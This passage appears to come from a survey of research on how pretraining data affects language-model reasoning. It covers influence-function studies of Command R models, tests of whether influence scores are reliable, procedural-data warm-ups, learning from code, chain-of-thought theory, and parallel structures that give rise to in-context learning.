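Ruis and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used the same method to compare reasoning with the recall of facts. They studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights (7B and 35B), which had the same pretraining data. Scoring the whole corpus for each question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents spread evenly over training. Each "document" was a 512-token passage, so the sample contained about 2.5 billion tokens.

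Each model answered 40 factual questions, 40 reasoning questions and 20 control questions. The 7B model's reasoning questions were 20 two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The 35B model had the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of reasoning problem that each model got right at least 80% of the time, and asked the models to write out their steps. Each model got half of its factual questions right.

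The scores cover the full answer, including the steps. A long answer contains more for a document to influence, so the researchers divided each score by the answer's information content, −log p(answer | question), which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If an answer contains 20 nats and a document would raise its log-probability by 0.1, the document's score is 0.005 per nat. Two hundred rankings of 5 million documents required a billion such scores.

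Ruis and colleagues had expected the models to retrieve the answers to individual steps. To solve (7 − 4) × 7, a model could recall from its training data that 7 − 4 = 3 and that 3 × 7 = 21. In that case, documents with those calculations should be highly influential, and questions with other numbers should depend on other documents. If the model has learned a method instead, the same documents should be influential whatever the numbers are.

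### The same documents for different numbers

Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores for pairs of questions across all 5 million documents. Pairs of factual questions had an average correlation of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Pairs of slope questions averaged 0.32 for the 7B model. In one pair from the 35B model, the written solutions differed only in their numbers, and the correlation was 0.89.

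The questions in each set also look alike, so the researchers wrote control questions that resemble them but require no reasoning. One was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" In the 7B model, its scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those of the slope questions. For each type of problem, they then found the highest correlation between a question of that type and any question outside it, which was 0.30 for slopes in the 35B model. They counted how many of the 190 pairs within the type had a higher correlation than that.

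| Type of problem | Model | Pairs above the outside maximum (of 190) | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 | 0.95 |

Linear equations are the exception. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation there to superficial similarity. They also note that the 35B model was less reliable at solving these equations, reaching 80% accuracy only when the unknown was called x and had a positive value.

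Layout affected the other problems too. Two slope questions with the same answer, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one solution had fewer line breaks. Two control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38 even though neither involved reasoning. The most highly correlated pairs shared both method and layout, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

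Written solutions to slope questions share most of their text, so a document that makes "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)" more probable will influence all of them, whether or not it helps the model subtract 62 from 19. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the models learned from shared documents which steps to take, but much weaker evidence about how they do the arithmetic. The result is compatible with the frequency effects that Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J, since a model could learn a general method and still make more mistakes with less common numbers.

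Documents that helped with one type of problem, such as slopes, did not tend to help with others, such as arithmetic or equations. The two models also depended on different documents. Across the 36 questions they had in common, the average correlation between the documents' influence scores for the two models was 0.02. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model learns different things from the same text, in line with what Grosse and colleagues saw. Errors in the scores could also lower the correlation between models, but random errors could not produce correlations of 0.9 within a single model.

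### Looking for the answers

The researchers next checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, contained its answer. They searched the top 100 documents for keywords and read the matches. They also used Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to search all 500, and checked what it found. For a reasoning question, they accepted an answer spread over several documents, with one step in each.

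For the 7B model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. The 7.4% doesn't match the two reasoning answers they report finding, which would be 5% of 40. For the 35B model, they found the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. The factual questions for the 35B model were more obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

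When the 7B model was asked about the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a list of trivia that includes almost the same question, with its answer. The documents ranked fourth, sixth and seventh by influence also contained the answer. For factual questions, some of the answers found in training documents were in other languages, including Portuguese and French.

The absence of answers from the sample does not fully explain the results for two-step arithmetic. The researchers searched part of the remaining sample and found the answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions. One document contained 4 + 5 = 9, which the model needed for (5 + 4) × 2, but it ranked 2,140th for that question. For another question, the two steps were in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st.

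For slopes and linear equations, however, the same search found the answers to only three steps outside the top 500. The sample contained few answers for the models to retrieve, so their absence from the top of the ranking is weak evidence against retrieval. For the 35B model, the researchers found only seven documents with the answer to any step, and four of those ranked in the top 0.02%. The case against retrieval therefore depends mainly on the 7B model's results on two-step arithmetic.

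A document that contains an answer can still be influential for a different reason. A page of exercises on the order of operations includes 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for the question (5 − 3) × 12, but it was also among the ten most influential documents for 10 other arithmetic questions. The trivia list, by comparison, was in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions.

### Formulas, code and StackExchange

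For slope questions, many of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope. At least one document that gave the method in code or mathematics ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another was a multiple-choice exercise with the same formula as the correct option. In all, the researchers found 7 different documents with code for the slope and 13 with equations.

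Ruis and colleagues also compared the mix of sources among the most influential documents with the mix in the pretraining data. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, was about 50 times as common as in the pretraining data for the 7B model and 62 times for the 35B model. For the top portions of the rankings more generally, they report that it was ten times as common. Other sources of code were about twice as common as in the pretraining data, even among the top 50,000 documents. For factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common.

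This doesn't show that code makes models better at reasoning, because code and StackExchange were just as over-represented at the other end of the rankings, among the documents that made the models' solutions less probable. They were also over-represented for the control questions, which need no reasoning. Code evidently has a strong influence on text of this kind, sometimes making it more probable and sometimes less. To find out whether code helps overall, researchers need to train models on different data, as they have done with code and, in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), with the output of simple algorithms.

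### Is the influence spread over more documents?

Ruis and colleagues say that the models rely on "a more general set of documents" for reasoning than for facts. Their evidence is that the same documents influenced many questions of one type, and that each document usually had less influence per nat on a reasoning question than on a factual one. The total influence also varied less between reasoning questions, which suggests that these questions depended less on whether a few particular documents were in the sample.

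A third measurement gave the opposite result for the 35B model. The top-ranked documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. Over the top 500, a document's influence was roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power −0.36 for reasoning questions the model answered correctly, and −0.32 for factual ones. At those rates, the 500th document has about 11% of the top document's influence for reasoning and 14% for facts.

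The top documents can have less influence on a reasoning question than on a factual one and still account for a larger share of the total. Suppose the positive scores add up to 100 for a factual question and 40 for a reasoning question, and the top documents contribute 20 and 10 respectively. They then have half as much influence on the reasoning question but account for 25% of its total, against 20% for the factual question. Influence on reasoning is therefore "spread across many documents" in the sense that single documents matter less and different questions share them, but not in the sense that influence is more evenly distributed among the documents for each question.

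Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence across many documents. They also consider noise, such as the top document for the reasoning question with the steepest decline. The question was about the slope between (41, 23) and (18, 92), and the document was about a 1946 lunar eclipse seen from a Pacific island. Irrelevant documents were more common in the 35B model's rankings, but the researchers would expect noise to affect factual questions as well.

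The lower influence per document can also be read another way, because high influence is not a reliable sign that a model is retrieving a fact from its training data. One control question gives the name (Wirtu) and height of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog, then asks for both, so the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Yet documents generally had more influence per nat on the control questions than on the reasoning questions.

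Low influence doesn't rule out retrieval either. The score estimates the effect of one more copy of a document, and if a million documents contain 7 − 4 = 3, another copy will make almost no difference, even if the model has memorised the sum. The rankings are less vulnerable to this problem, because documents with the sum should still rank above documents without it. In the arithmetic questions, documents with the sum mostly did not rank near the top.

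### What the study leaves out

Ruis and colleagues consider the size of their sample their most important limitation. The models might depend on documents so rare that a random 2.5 billion tokens includes none of them, and the rankings would then compare only documents that hardly matter. The researchers think this is unlikely because the top documents are plainly relevant, the correlations are strong, and the control questions do not show the same pattern. They also doubt that a model would need rare documents for mathematics as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

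These replies are persuasive for arithmetic, since sums with numbers up to 20 must be common in any large corpus, but less so for slopes. A question about the points (41, 23) and (18, 92) may have appeared in a handful of documents or none, and a sample could easily miss them. But the model answered most such questions correctly, and its training data is unlikely to have contained them all.

The scores also cover only the weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They treat the attention layers, which move information between positions, as fixed. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that some reasoning may happen in the attention layers, and suggest that these layers may determine the numbers in a solution, since the numbers had little effect on the correlations. If so, the scores would reflect how the models learned to set out a solution but miss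 much of how they learned to calculate.

The study also leaves out fine-tuning data. The answers came from models that Cohere had fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the researchers scored only pretraining documents. They cite evidence that this kind of fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. That may not hold for current models, which often learn to reason from long worked solutions after pretraining. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies influence functions to this kind of training data.

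Finally, the problems were easy. None had a fraction as its answer, and the researchers chose them because the models could already solve them. Ruis and colleagues claim only that a model can, in principle, produce a chain of reasoning by combining what it learned from documents about similar procedures. They accept that a model may retrieve answers that appear often enough in its training data, and that its reasoning can be fragile.

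### How reliable are influence scores?

These findings depend on the scores identifying documents that really affect the model. Ruis and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning models, removing the most influential examples from the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning again. They compared the result with removing random examples and with removing the examples whose gradients were most similar to the test question's. The table gives the results for the largest number of examples removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher is worse.

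| Test | Examples removed | Random | Similar gradients | EK-FAC influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7B model, reading questions with some arithmetic (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B model, multiple-choice reading questions (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples with the highest influence scores did the most damage in all three tests, except when 1,000 examples were removed from the first set of reading questions. There, choosing examples by gradient similarity lowered accuracy slightly more (to 49%, against 50%). The tests show that the scores have some causal meaning, but they covered only a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Ruis and colleagues considered a similar test on pretraining data too expensive.

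Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7B models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then used influence functions to look for the examples behind a harmful answer. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the top-ranked example was harmful between 0.1% and 21% of the time, depending on the model and method. Simply comparing the models' internal activations found a harmful example at least 96% of the time.

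They offer three explanations. The approximations needed for large models may remove most of the information in the Hessian. The models may not have reached a minimum. The size of a change in the weights may also be a poor guide to the change in behaviour, since fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its weights equally far but made only one of the two models unsafe. This last argument is less damaging than it looks, because two changes of the same size can point in different directions, and the influence score accounts for direction through ∇f.

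Li and colleagues' results also don't transfer directly to the Cohere models, because their study did not test EK-FAC or pretraining data and used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. Influence functions did well on one task, the one most like Ruis and colleagues' questions. Given a simple arithmetic problem with a worked solution, they picked out a training example with the same type of calculation 94% to 99% of the time. But comparing gradients without the Hessian worked just as well, so the Hessian contributed little to this result.

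Direct tests against retraining still use small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) checks a new method on GPT-2 against a hundred fine-tuning runs, each on a different half of the data. A good method should predict which halves lead to a higher loss on a given passage.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, controlling which examples each model saw, and compared three methods, including K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds. High-scoring examples were, on average, relevant to the grammatical pattern or fact being tested, but they did not always contain it. This supports conclusions drawn from many documents, such as the correlations between slope questions, more than it supports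 explanations of why any one document ranks near the top.

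## Does training on procedures make models reason better?

Language models learn ordinary text faster if they first train briefly on sequences generated by simple algorithms, but their scores on reasoning tests mostly rise by only a point or two. A model can learn to carry out a procedure by training on a document that states it, provided the model has already learned how such documents relate to worked examples. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that changed how models were trained, whereas Ruis and colleagues could only estimate which documents had influenced a finished model.

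"Procedural data" usually means only the output of a simple algorithm, such as a list of numbers followed by the same numbers in order. Unlike the documents that Ruis and colleagues found for slopes, it doesn't explain the method, so the model has to work out the rule from examples.

### Training on the output of simple algorithms

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues trained tiny models, mostly with two layers, on one kind of procedural data and then fine-tuned them on a different task. In the retrieval task, the model sees 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one symbol. The other tasks include sorting ten numbers, adding five-digit numbers, and adding ten-digit numbers with the digits reversed, which lets the model carry in the same direction as it writes.

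The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The figures come from *Procedural Pretraining*, a longer study by the same team with fuller results. In the stack example, P removes the last number added, and the model lists the remaining numbers from the top down.

| First trained on | Example | Retrieval (%) | Addition (%) | Reversed addition (%) | Sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
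| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | ( [ { } ] ) | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | as above | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Stack operations | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Copying | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 | 18.8 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 19.9 |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Cellular automaton | rows of 0s and 1s | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

Different sources helped with different tasks. Nested brackets helped most with retrieval, perhaps because closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it. But models trained first on copying were far worse at sorting than models with no earlier training. Only brackets of 16 kinds helped with all four tasks. The results for reversed addition varied widely between runs.

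The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, so it came from the order of the symbols rather than from which symbols appeared.

The researchers also tested which trained layers help, by transferring only some of them to a new model and giving the rest random weights. When the original model had been trained on copying, transferring all its layers gave a score of 18.8% on retrieval, while transferring only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The attention layers had evidently learned something useful for retrieval, and the other trained layers interfered with it. On reversed addition, transferring only the attention layers did worse than transferring either the feed-forward layers alone or the whole model.

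Layers from different models can also work together. Shinnick and colleagues combined attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward layers from one trained on the cellular automaton. After fine-tuning, the combined model scored between 80% and 99% on each of the four tasks.

### A short warm-up before ordinary text

*Procedural Pretraining* tests whether training on procedures also helps with ordinary text. Models with about 124 million weights first trained on a few million procedural tokens, then on web text, documented code or mathematical problems. The most useful procedures were sorting, removing duplicates, and merging two lists without duplicates. About 2 million procedural tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the main corpus, were enough to beat ordinary training, and adding more did not always help.

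With a warm-up of this kind, models reached the same loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics, although the warm-up for mathematics took about 10 million procedural tokens. The savings were smaller for models with 1.3 billion weights, which needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code. When trained on the full corpus, these larger models had a perplexity on web text of 27.3 with the warm-up and 28.8 without it.

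Scores on common-sense reasoning tests improved much less, from 37.3% to 38.2% on ARC-Easy and from 27.6% to 28.3% on HellaSwag. Both tests are multiple-choice, and guessing gives about 25%, so the models scored barely above chance on HellaSwag with or without the warm-up. They had also trained on little text for their size. The 1.3-billion-weight model was trained on about five tokens of web text per weight, and the warm-up may help less in a longer run.

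### Learned methods or better starting weights?

A neural network learns more easily from some starting weights than from others, so a warm-up might help just by giving the weights a better range of sizes. To test this, the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The benefit disappeared on retrieval and addition, but some of it remained on sorting. Shinnick and colleagues found that some also remained after shuffling when the models learned to predict ordinary language. *Procedural Pretraining* reports the shuffling test only for algorithmic tasks, so a better range of weight sizes may account for part of its savings on web text.

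*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied source. Each training sequence shows a grid of cells changing over time, and the rule for how each cell depends on its neighbours is a small network with random weights. Every sequence has a different rule, so the language model cannot memorise the rules and has to infer each one from the sequence. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity by 4% to 6% in most tests, and worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. It also worked better than starting from weights set to match simple statistics of trained weights, which is evidence that the models learned more than a good range of weights.

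The effect on reasoning was mixed. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's school word problems, a model with 1.6 billion weights solved 37.9% of them at least once in 32 attempts with the warm-up and 36.6% without it. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of tasks, the warm-up raised the score with four attempts from 25.9% to 36.5%.

The two studies also differ on which layers carry the benefit. For web text, *Procedural Pretraining* reports the best results from keeping only the feed-forward layers, whereas Lee and colleagues found that attention mattered most and that keeping the feed-forward layers was harmful. The studies used different procedural data, so the effect of a warm-up may depend on which data is used.

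*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, with models of up to 7 billion weights trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The main warm-up used brackets that can overlap, as in ( [ ) ]. It raised the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense by 1.3 points for models with 3 billion weights and by 0.6 points for the 7-billion-weight model. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made almost no difference.

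On one corpus, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the warm-up did slightly better after 63 billion tokens than one trained without it did after 84 billion. But on the Olmo 3 data mixture, models of this size gained nothing from the warm-up, and the researchers could not explain why.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the warm-up made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, in all twelve combinations of model size and corpus. They found no consistent improvement in grammar, although earlier work had attributed the benefit to grammar because matching brackets resembles matching a verb to a distant subject. They conclude that the warm-up mainly improves retrieval from a long context. Better retrieval would help a model use the information in a problem, but it is much less than learning a method for solving it.

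Training models to remove duplicate symbols lowered the average score by 7.2 points in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, although it was one of the best tasks in *Procedural Pretraining*. They suggest this is because the task only requires tracking which symbols have appeared, not where. The length of the warm-up may also matter, because theirs was far longer than the one in *Procedural Pretraining*, which reports that models can train too much on this task.

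### Documents that state a procedure

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a method from a document that describes it, which none of the experiments above did. They fine-tuned existing models on the code of 200 short, randomly generated Python functions. For 100 of these, the models also saw worked examples of the code applied to particular numbers. The models then had to give the outputs of the other 100 functions without the code in the prompt.

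Training on the code alone had little or no effect. When Qwen3-14B trained first on functions that came with examples and then on the code of functions that didn't, it gave the right output 37% of the time. After the first stage, seeing a function's code was about as useful as seeing up to 100 worked examples of it. The models learned better from code than from English descriptions of the same functions. The researchers also had to vary the wording that introduced each function.

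This supports the idea that models can learn a method from a document, but only under certain conditions. The models were still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt. Ordinary pretraining has not yet been shown to provide the same conditions, although web pages and textbooks often put a method next to worked examples.

Learning from a stated procedure can also weaken frequency effects like those that McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of new ciphers in which some shifts were much more common than others. Its accuracy again depended on the shift. When they trained it on code for the ciphers instead, its accuracy varied less between shifts. Training on both gave the best results.

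*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) gives further evidence that models learn more than the surface form of code. Models fine-tuned on invented algorithms written only in Python could also use those algorithms in other programming languages.

### How much code should a corpus contain?

Computer code is the largest natural source of explicit procedures, and controlled studies have found that training on it improves some reasoning scores. Liu and colleagues used their catalogue of 92 models to estimate how much code is best. They trained a statistical model to predict each language model's test scores from its size, architecture and training data, then examined how the predictions changed with the share of code.

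Models with more code in their training data did better on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. Above roughly 20% to 25% code, they did worse on tests of language and common sense. A code share of 15% to 25% seemed to be the best compromise, while about 8% was best for language tasks alone.

The evidence for this trade-off is a correlation across finished models that differ in many ways. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained models with 460 million weights on different data mixtures, and the results largely agreed with the correlation. However, these models were trained on only 10 billion tokens each and evaluated on loss instead of accuracy. The experiments also can't isolate the effect of the procedures in code, because code differs from prose in vocabulary and layout too, and adding code to a fixed number of training tokens means removing something else.

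### Mathematics and code in fine-tuning data

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* uses influence functions to examine the worked solutions that models train on after pretraining. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the most influential examples for mathematics and for programming mostly came from the same subject, but examples from each subject also helped with the other. Mathematical problems with explicit variables, and harder problems in general, had the most influence on programming.

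The study includes only examples with positive influence, so it may overstate how much code helps overall. In Ruis and colleagues' rankings, code was also common among the documents with negative influence.

The researchers checked some of their conclusions by retraining. Hard mathematics and easy programming problems had the most favourable scores, so they replaced easy mathematics problems with harder ones and hard programming problems with easier ones. After fine-tuning on the new set of 17,000 examples, a model with 7 billion weights scored 20% instead of 10% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

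The AIME gain amounts to only three more problems, six instead of three, because the competition has just 30 a year. The opposite change, to easier mathematics and harder programming, also raised the score, to 13%. With a 14-billion-weight model, the recommended mixture raised the AIME score only from 20% to 23% and made almost no difference to programming. The experiment also changed the mathematics and programming problems together, so we can't tell how much either helped the other.

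Many of the solutions include a search for another approach after the right answer, which some researchers consider wasted effort. In a second check, removing these passages lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 77.2% to 73.8%. The steps in a solution can therefore matter even when its answer stays the same.

### Why intermediate steps help

Language models often answer better after writing out intermediate steps, even though the steps add no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proposed that this happens because of how training text is arranged. For example, a page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages discuss the climate of France's capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can connect the two facts.

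Suppose that heavy rain (A) makes a river rise (B), and that a high river closes a bridge (C). Some documents mention the rain and the river, others the river and the bridge, but none mention the rain and the bridge. The river is high on 90% of rainy days. The bridge closes on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of days when it is not. If rain affects the bridge only through the river, then

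P(C | A) = P(C | B) P(B | A) + P(C | not B) P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that has never seen rain and the bridge together can't estimate this directly, but it can learn each probability on the right. If it first writes whether the river is high and then predicts the bridge's state, its predictions will average close to 0.73 over many attempts.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce the error in an idealised chain where only neighbouring variables appear together. Their proof assumes that training fits the data but also pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities. Rain and the bridge never appear together in the data, so the direct estimate is 0.5. Neighbouring variables do appear together, which keeps their estimates closer to the true values. If the model estimates 0.82 instead of 0.9, 0.74 instead of 0.8 and 0.18 instead of 0.1, going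 through the river gives about 0.64, which is closer than 0.5 to the true value of 0.73.

The researchers then trained small models on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed a small group of variables that directly or indirectly affect one another, and the groups overlapped. They kept certain pairs of related variables from appearing together in training, then tested the models on those pairs.

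Intermediate steps made the models' estimates much more accurate, even when the models chose the steps themselves. Irrelevant steps did not help. Steps also helped little when each example showed nearly all the variables, or when the groups contained weakly related variables. The models' direct estimates were already almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in the local groups.

Training on local examples was also more efficient. A locally trained model that predicted in steps needed less than a third as much training to reach the same accuracy as a model that saw all the variables together, including the test pairs, and predicted without steps.

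These results show that the arrangement of training data can make intermediate steps helpful, at least in small artificial worlds with strong dependencies. But each step only states the value of a variable, such as whether the river is high. Prystawski and colleagues leave open how models learn to reason with abstract principles, which would include formulas like the one for slope.

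## Do parallel structures in text give rise to in-context learning?

Ordinary text often contains pairs of phrases that follow a similar template, and practice at predicting them seems to help language models learn from examples in a prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models further on text in which they had disrupted these pairs. The models lost about half their accuracy on in-context learning tasks, while disrupting the same number of random tokens made little difference on average. But GPT-2 could already learn from context before this training, so the result doesn't establish that parallel structures gave it the ability.

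### Examples in prompts and in ordinary text

Given the prompt "dog anjing, cat kucing, lion singa, elephant", a capable language model will continue with "gajah", the Indonesian word for elephant. Wibisono and Wang (2024) give this example in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* and point out that the training data probably contains few sequences like it. Next-token prediction also doesn't specifically reward learning from examples in a prompt.

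Ordinary prose contains many phrases that resemble each other. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give the example "Alex has a pet snake. Blake has a pet hamster." After reading the first sentence and "Blake has a", most people could guess that a pet comes next. Writers use parallel sentences because they are easier to understand, and people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just read or heard. A model can therefore use the first sentence to better predict the second, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may help it learn to use examples in prompts.

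Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a testable hypothesis. Their main example is a passage about deaths among newborns in Gaza, which contains the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases mention mortality and end with "in" and a year, so they resemble two worked examples of one task, in which the input is everything before the year and the output is the year. The same passage has looser pairs, such as "among Palestine" and "in Gaza", or "We will estimate" and "it can be".

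Formally, a phrase is a pair (c, x), where x is its last token and c is the text before it. A parallel structure consists of two phrases that follow the same probability distribution and appear in the same context window, the stretch of text the model processes at once.

### Finding the pairs

Two phrases are too few for an ordinary statistical test of whether they come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues instead reasoned that if two phrases are examples of the same task, training on one should improve a model's prediction of the other. They took the smallest GPT-2 model, with weights w, and trained it for one step on the earlier phrase:

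w′ = w + η ∇log p(x₁ | c₁; w).

They then measured how much this step raised the log-probability of the later phrase's last token:

α = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w).

The step size, η, was 0.0001. If the step raises the probability of "2013" from 2% to 2.2%, then α is log 1.1, or about 0.095. The researchers ranked the pairs by α and treated the highest-scoring ones as parallel structures.

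For a small step, α is approximately η times the dot product of the two phrases' gradients. This is similar to the influence scores that Ruis and colleagues used, but it omits the Hessian and uses single phrases instead of documents.

Scoring every pair exactly would have taken too long, because each earlier phrase in a 1,024-token window would have needed its own training step. So the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time, which cut the number of steps per window from about a thousand to eight. They also limited each later phrase to 12 tokens, while an earlier phrase could include everything before it in the window. On a sample of 10,000 windows, scores from training on batches correlated at 0.71 with scores from training on each phrase separately.

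When earlier phrases are batched, the method can't tell which of the 128 matches the later one. This matters little here because the experiment altered only the later phrase. A bigger problem is that the method depends on how GPT-2 Small generalises. It will miss any parallel that this model doesn't detect, and it may include phrases that share a topic but no template. For example, one training step on a passage about Gaza probably makes the word "Gaza" more likely in many kinds of phrase.

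### Disrupting the pairs

Chen and colleagues continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on OpenWebText, a public substitute for GPT-2's original training data. Before training, they replaced the last token of each high-scoring later phrase with a random token from the vocabulary, so "Infant mortality in 2013" might become "Infant mortality in sandwich". They made separate versions of the text, treating the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of pairs as parallel structures. For comparison, they trained models on unaltered text and on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens replaced.

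They tested the models on nine simple tasks, with 64, 96 or 128 examples in the prompt. Four tasks used knowledge of English, such as changing "fly" to "flew" or deciding whether two words are synonyms or antonyms. The other five were symbolic, such as copying a list of words, giving its last word, or deciding whether it contains a certain word. The table gives average accuracy in percentage points above random guessing.

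| Training text | 117M | 345M | 744M | 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.4 | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens replaced | 17.3 | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Parallel structures replaced | 5.1 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| Parallel structures replaced, except repetitions | 7.3 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Other long-range dependencies replaced | 12.3 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

Averaged over the four models, replacing parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1% relative to unaltered text, and replacing random tokens lowered it by 1.5%. Random replacement lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 23% but raised that of the two largest by 10% and 6%. Chen and colleagues describe both kinds of replacement as harmful, but on average random replacement harmed only the smallest model.

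The fairest comparison is therefore between the two kinds of noise. By that measure, the smallest model lost 71% of its accuracy when parallel structures were disrupted, and the largest lost 42%. Chen and colleagues say that the effect holds as models grow. It does over this range, but the relative loss shrinks. The largest model they tested is tiny by current standards, so the effect could be much weaker in the models people use today.

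A model can fail these tasks because it doesn't infer the task from the examples in its prompt, or because it can't perform the task. To separate these causes, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, which teaches the task by changing the weights. The smallest model then averaged 49.9% if the parallel structures in its earlier training text had been disrupted, and 50.4% if that text had contained random noise instead. For the largest model, the figures were 62.4% and 62.1%. The models could evidently still learn the tasks, so disrupting parallel structures had mainly hurt their ability to learn them from a prompt.

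### Is it only repetition?

Exact repetitions are also parallel structures, and they could explain the whole effect. Earlier research had linked in-context learning to repeated text through induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Chen and colleagues therefore reran the experiment, excluding pairs that end in the same two tokens, such as "mortality rates in 2013" and "mortality rates again in 2013". They replaced the highest-scoring of the remaining pairs.

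Accuracy still fell by 37.9% on average, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. But it fell by 67% in the smallest model and only 18% in the largest. Most of the largest model's drop came from three tasks: copying, giving the last word, and changing between upper and lower case. It scored 59.8 points on changing verb forms, compared with 59.2 after training on unaltered text.

These models lost an average of 81.8% of their accuracy on the copying task, even though their training text still contained repeated phrases. Chen and colleagues infer that practice with one kind of parallel structure helps models with another. A simpler possibility is that the altered text lost many repetitions of single words, which would directly discourage copying. The rule spared only pairs whose last two tokens matched, so "in Gaza" followed by "near Gaza" would still be disrupted.

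Another explanation is that parallel structures matter only because they make distant text useful. Distant text can help in other ways too, as when an article names a person at the start and mentions them again at the end. The researchers scored each token by how much its probability rose when GPT-2 Small could use the whole preceding window instead of a short segment:

β = log p(x | all earlier text) − log p(x | segment).

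They then replaced high-scoring tokens that were not part of a parallel structure. This lowered accuracy by 17.5% on average, but by less than 3% in each of the two largest models. Parallel structures evidently contribute something to in-context learning that other long-range dependencies don't.

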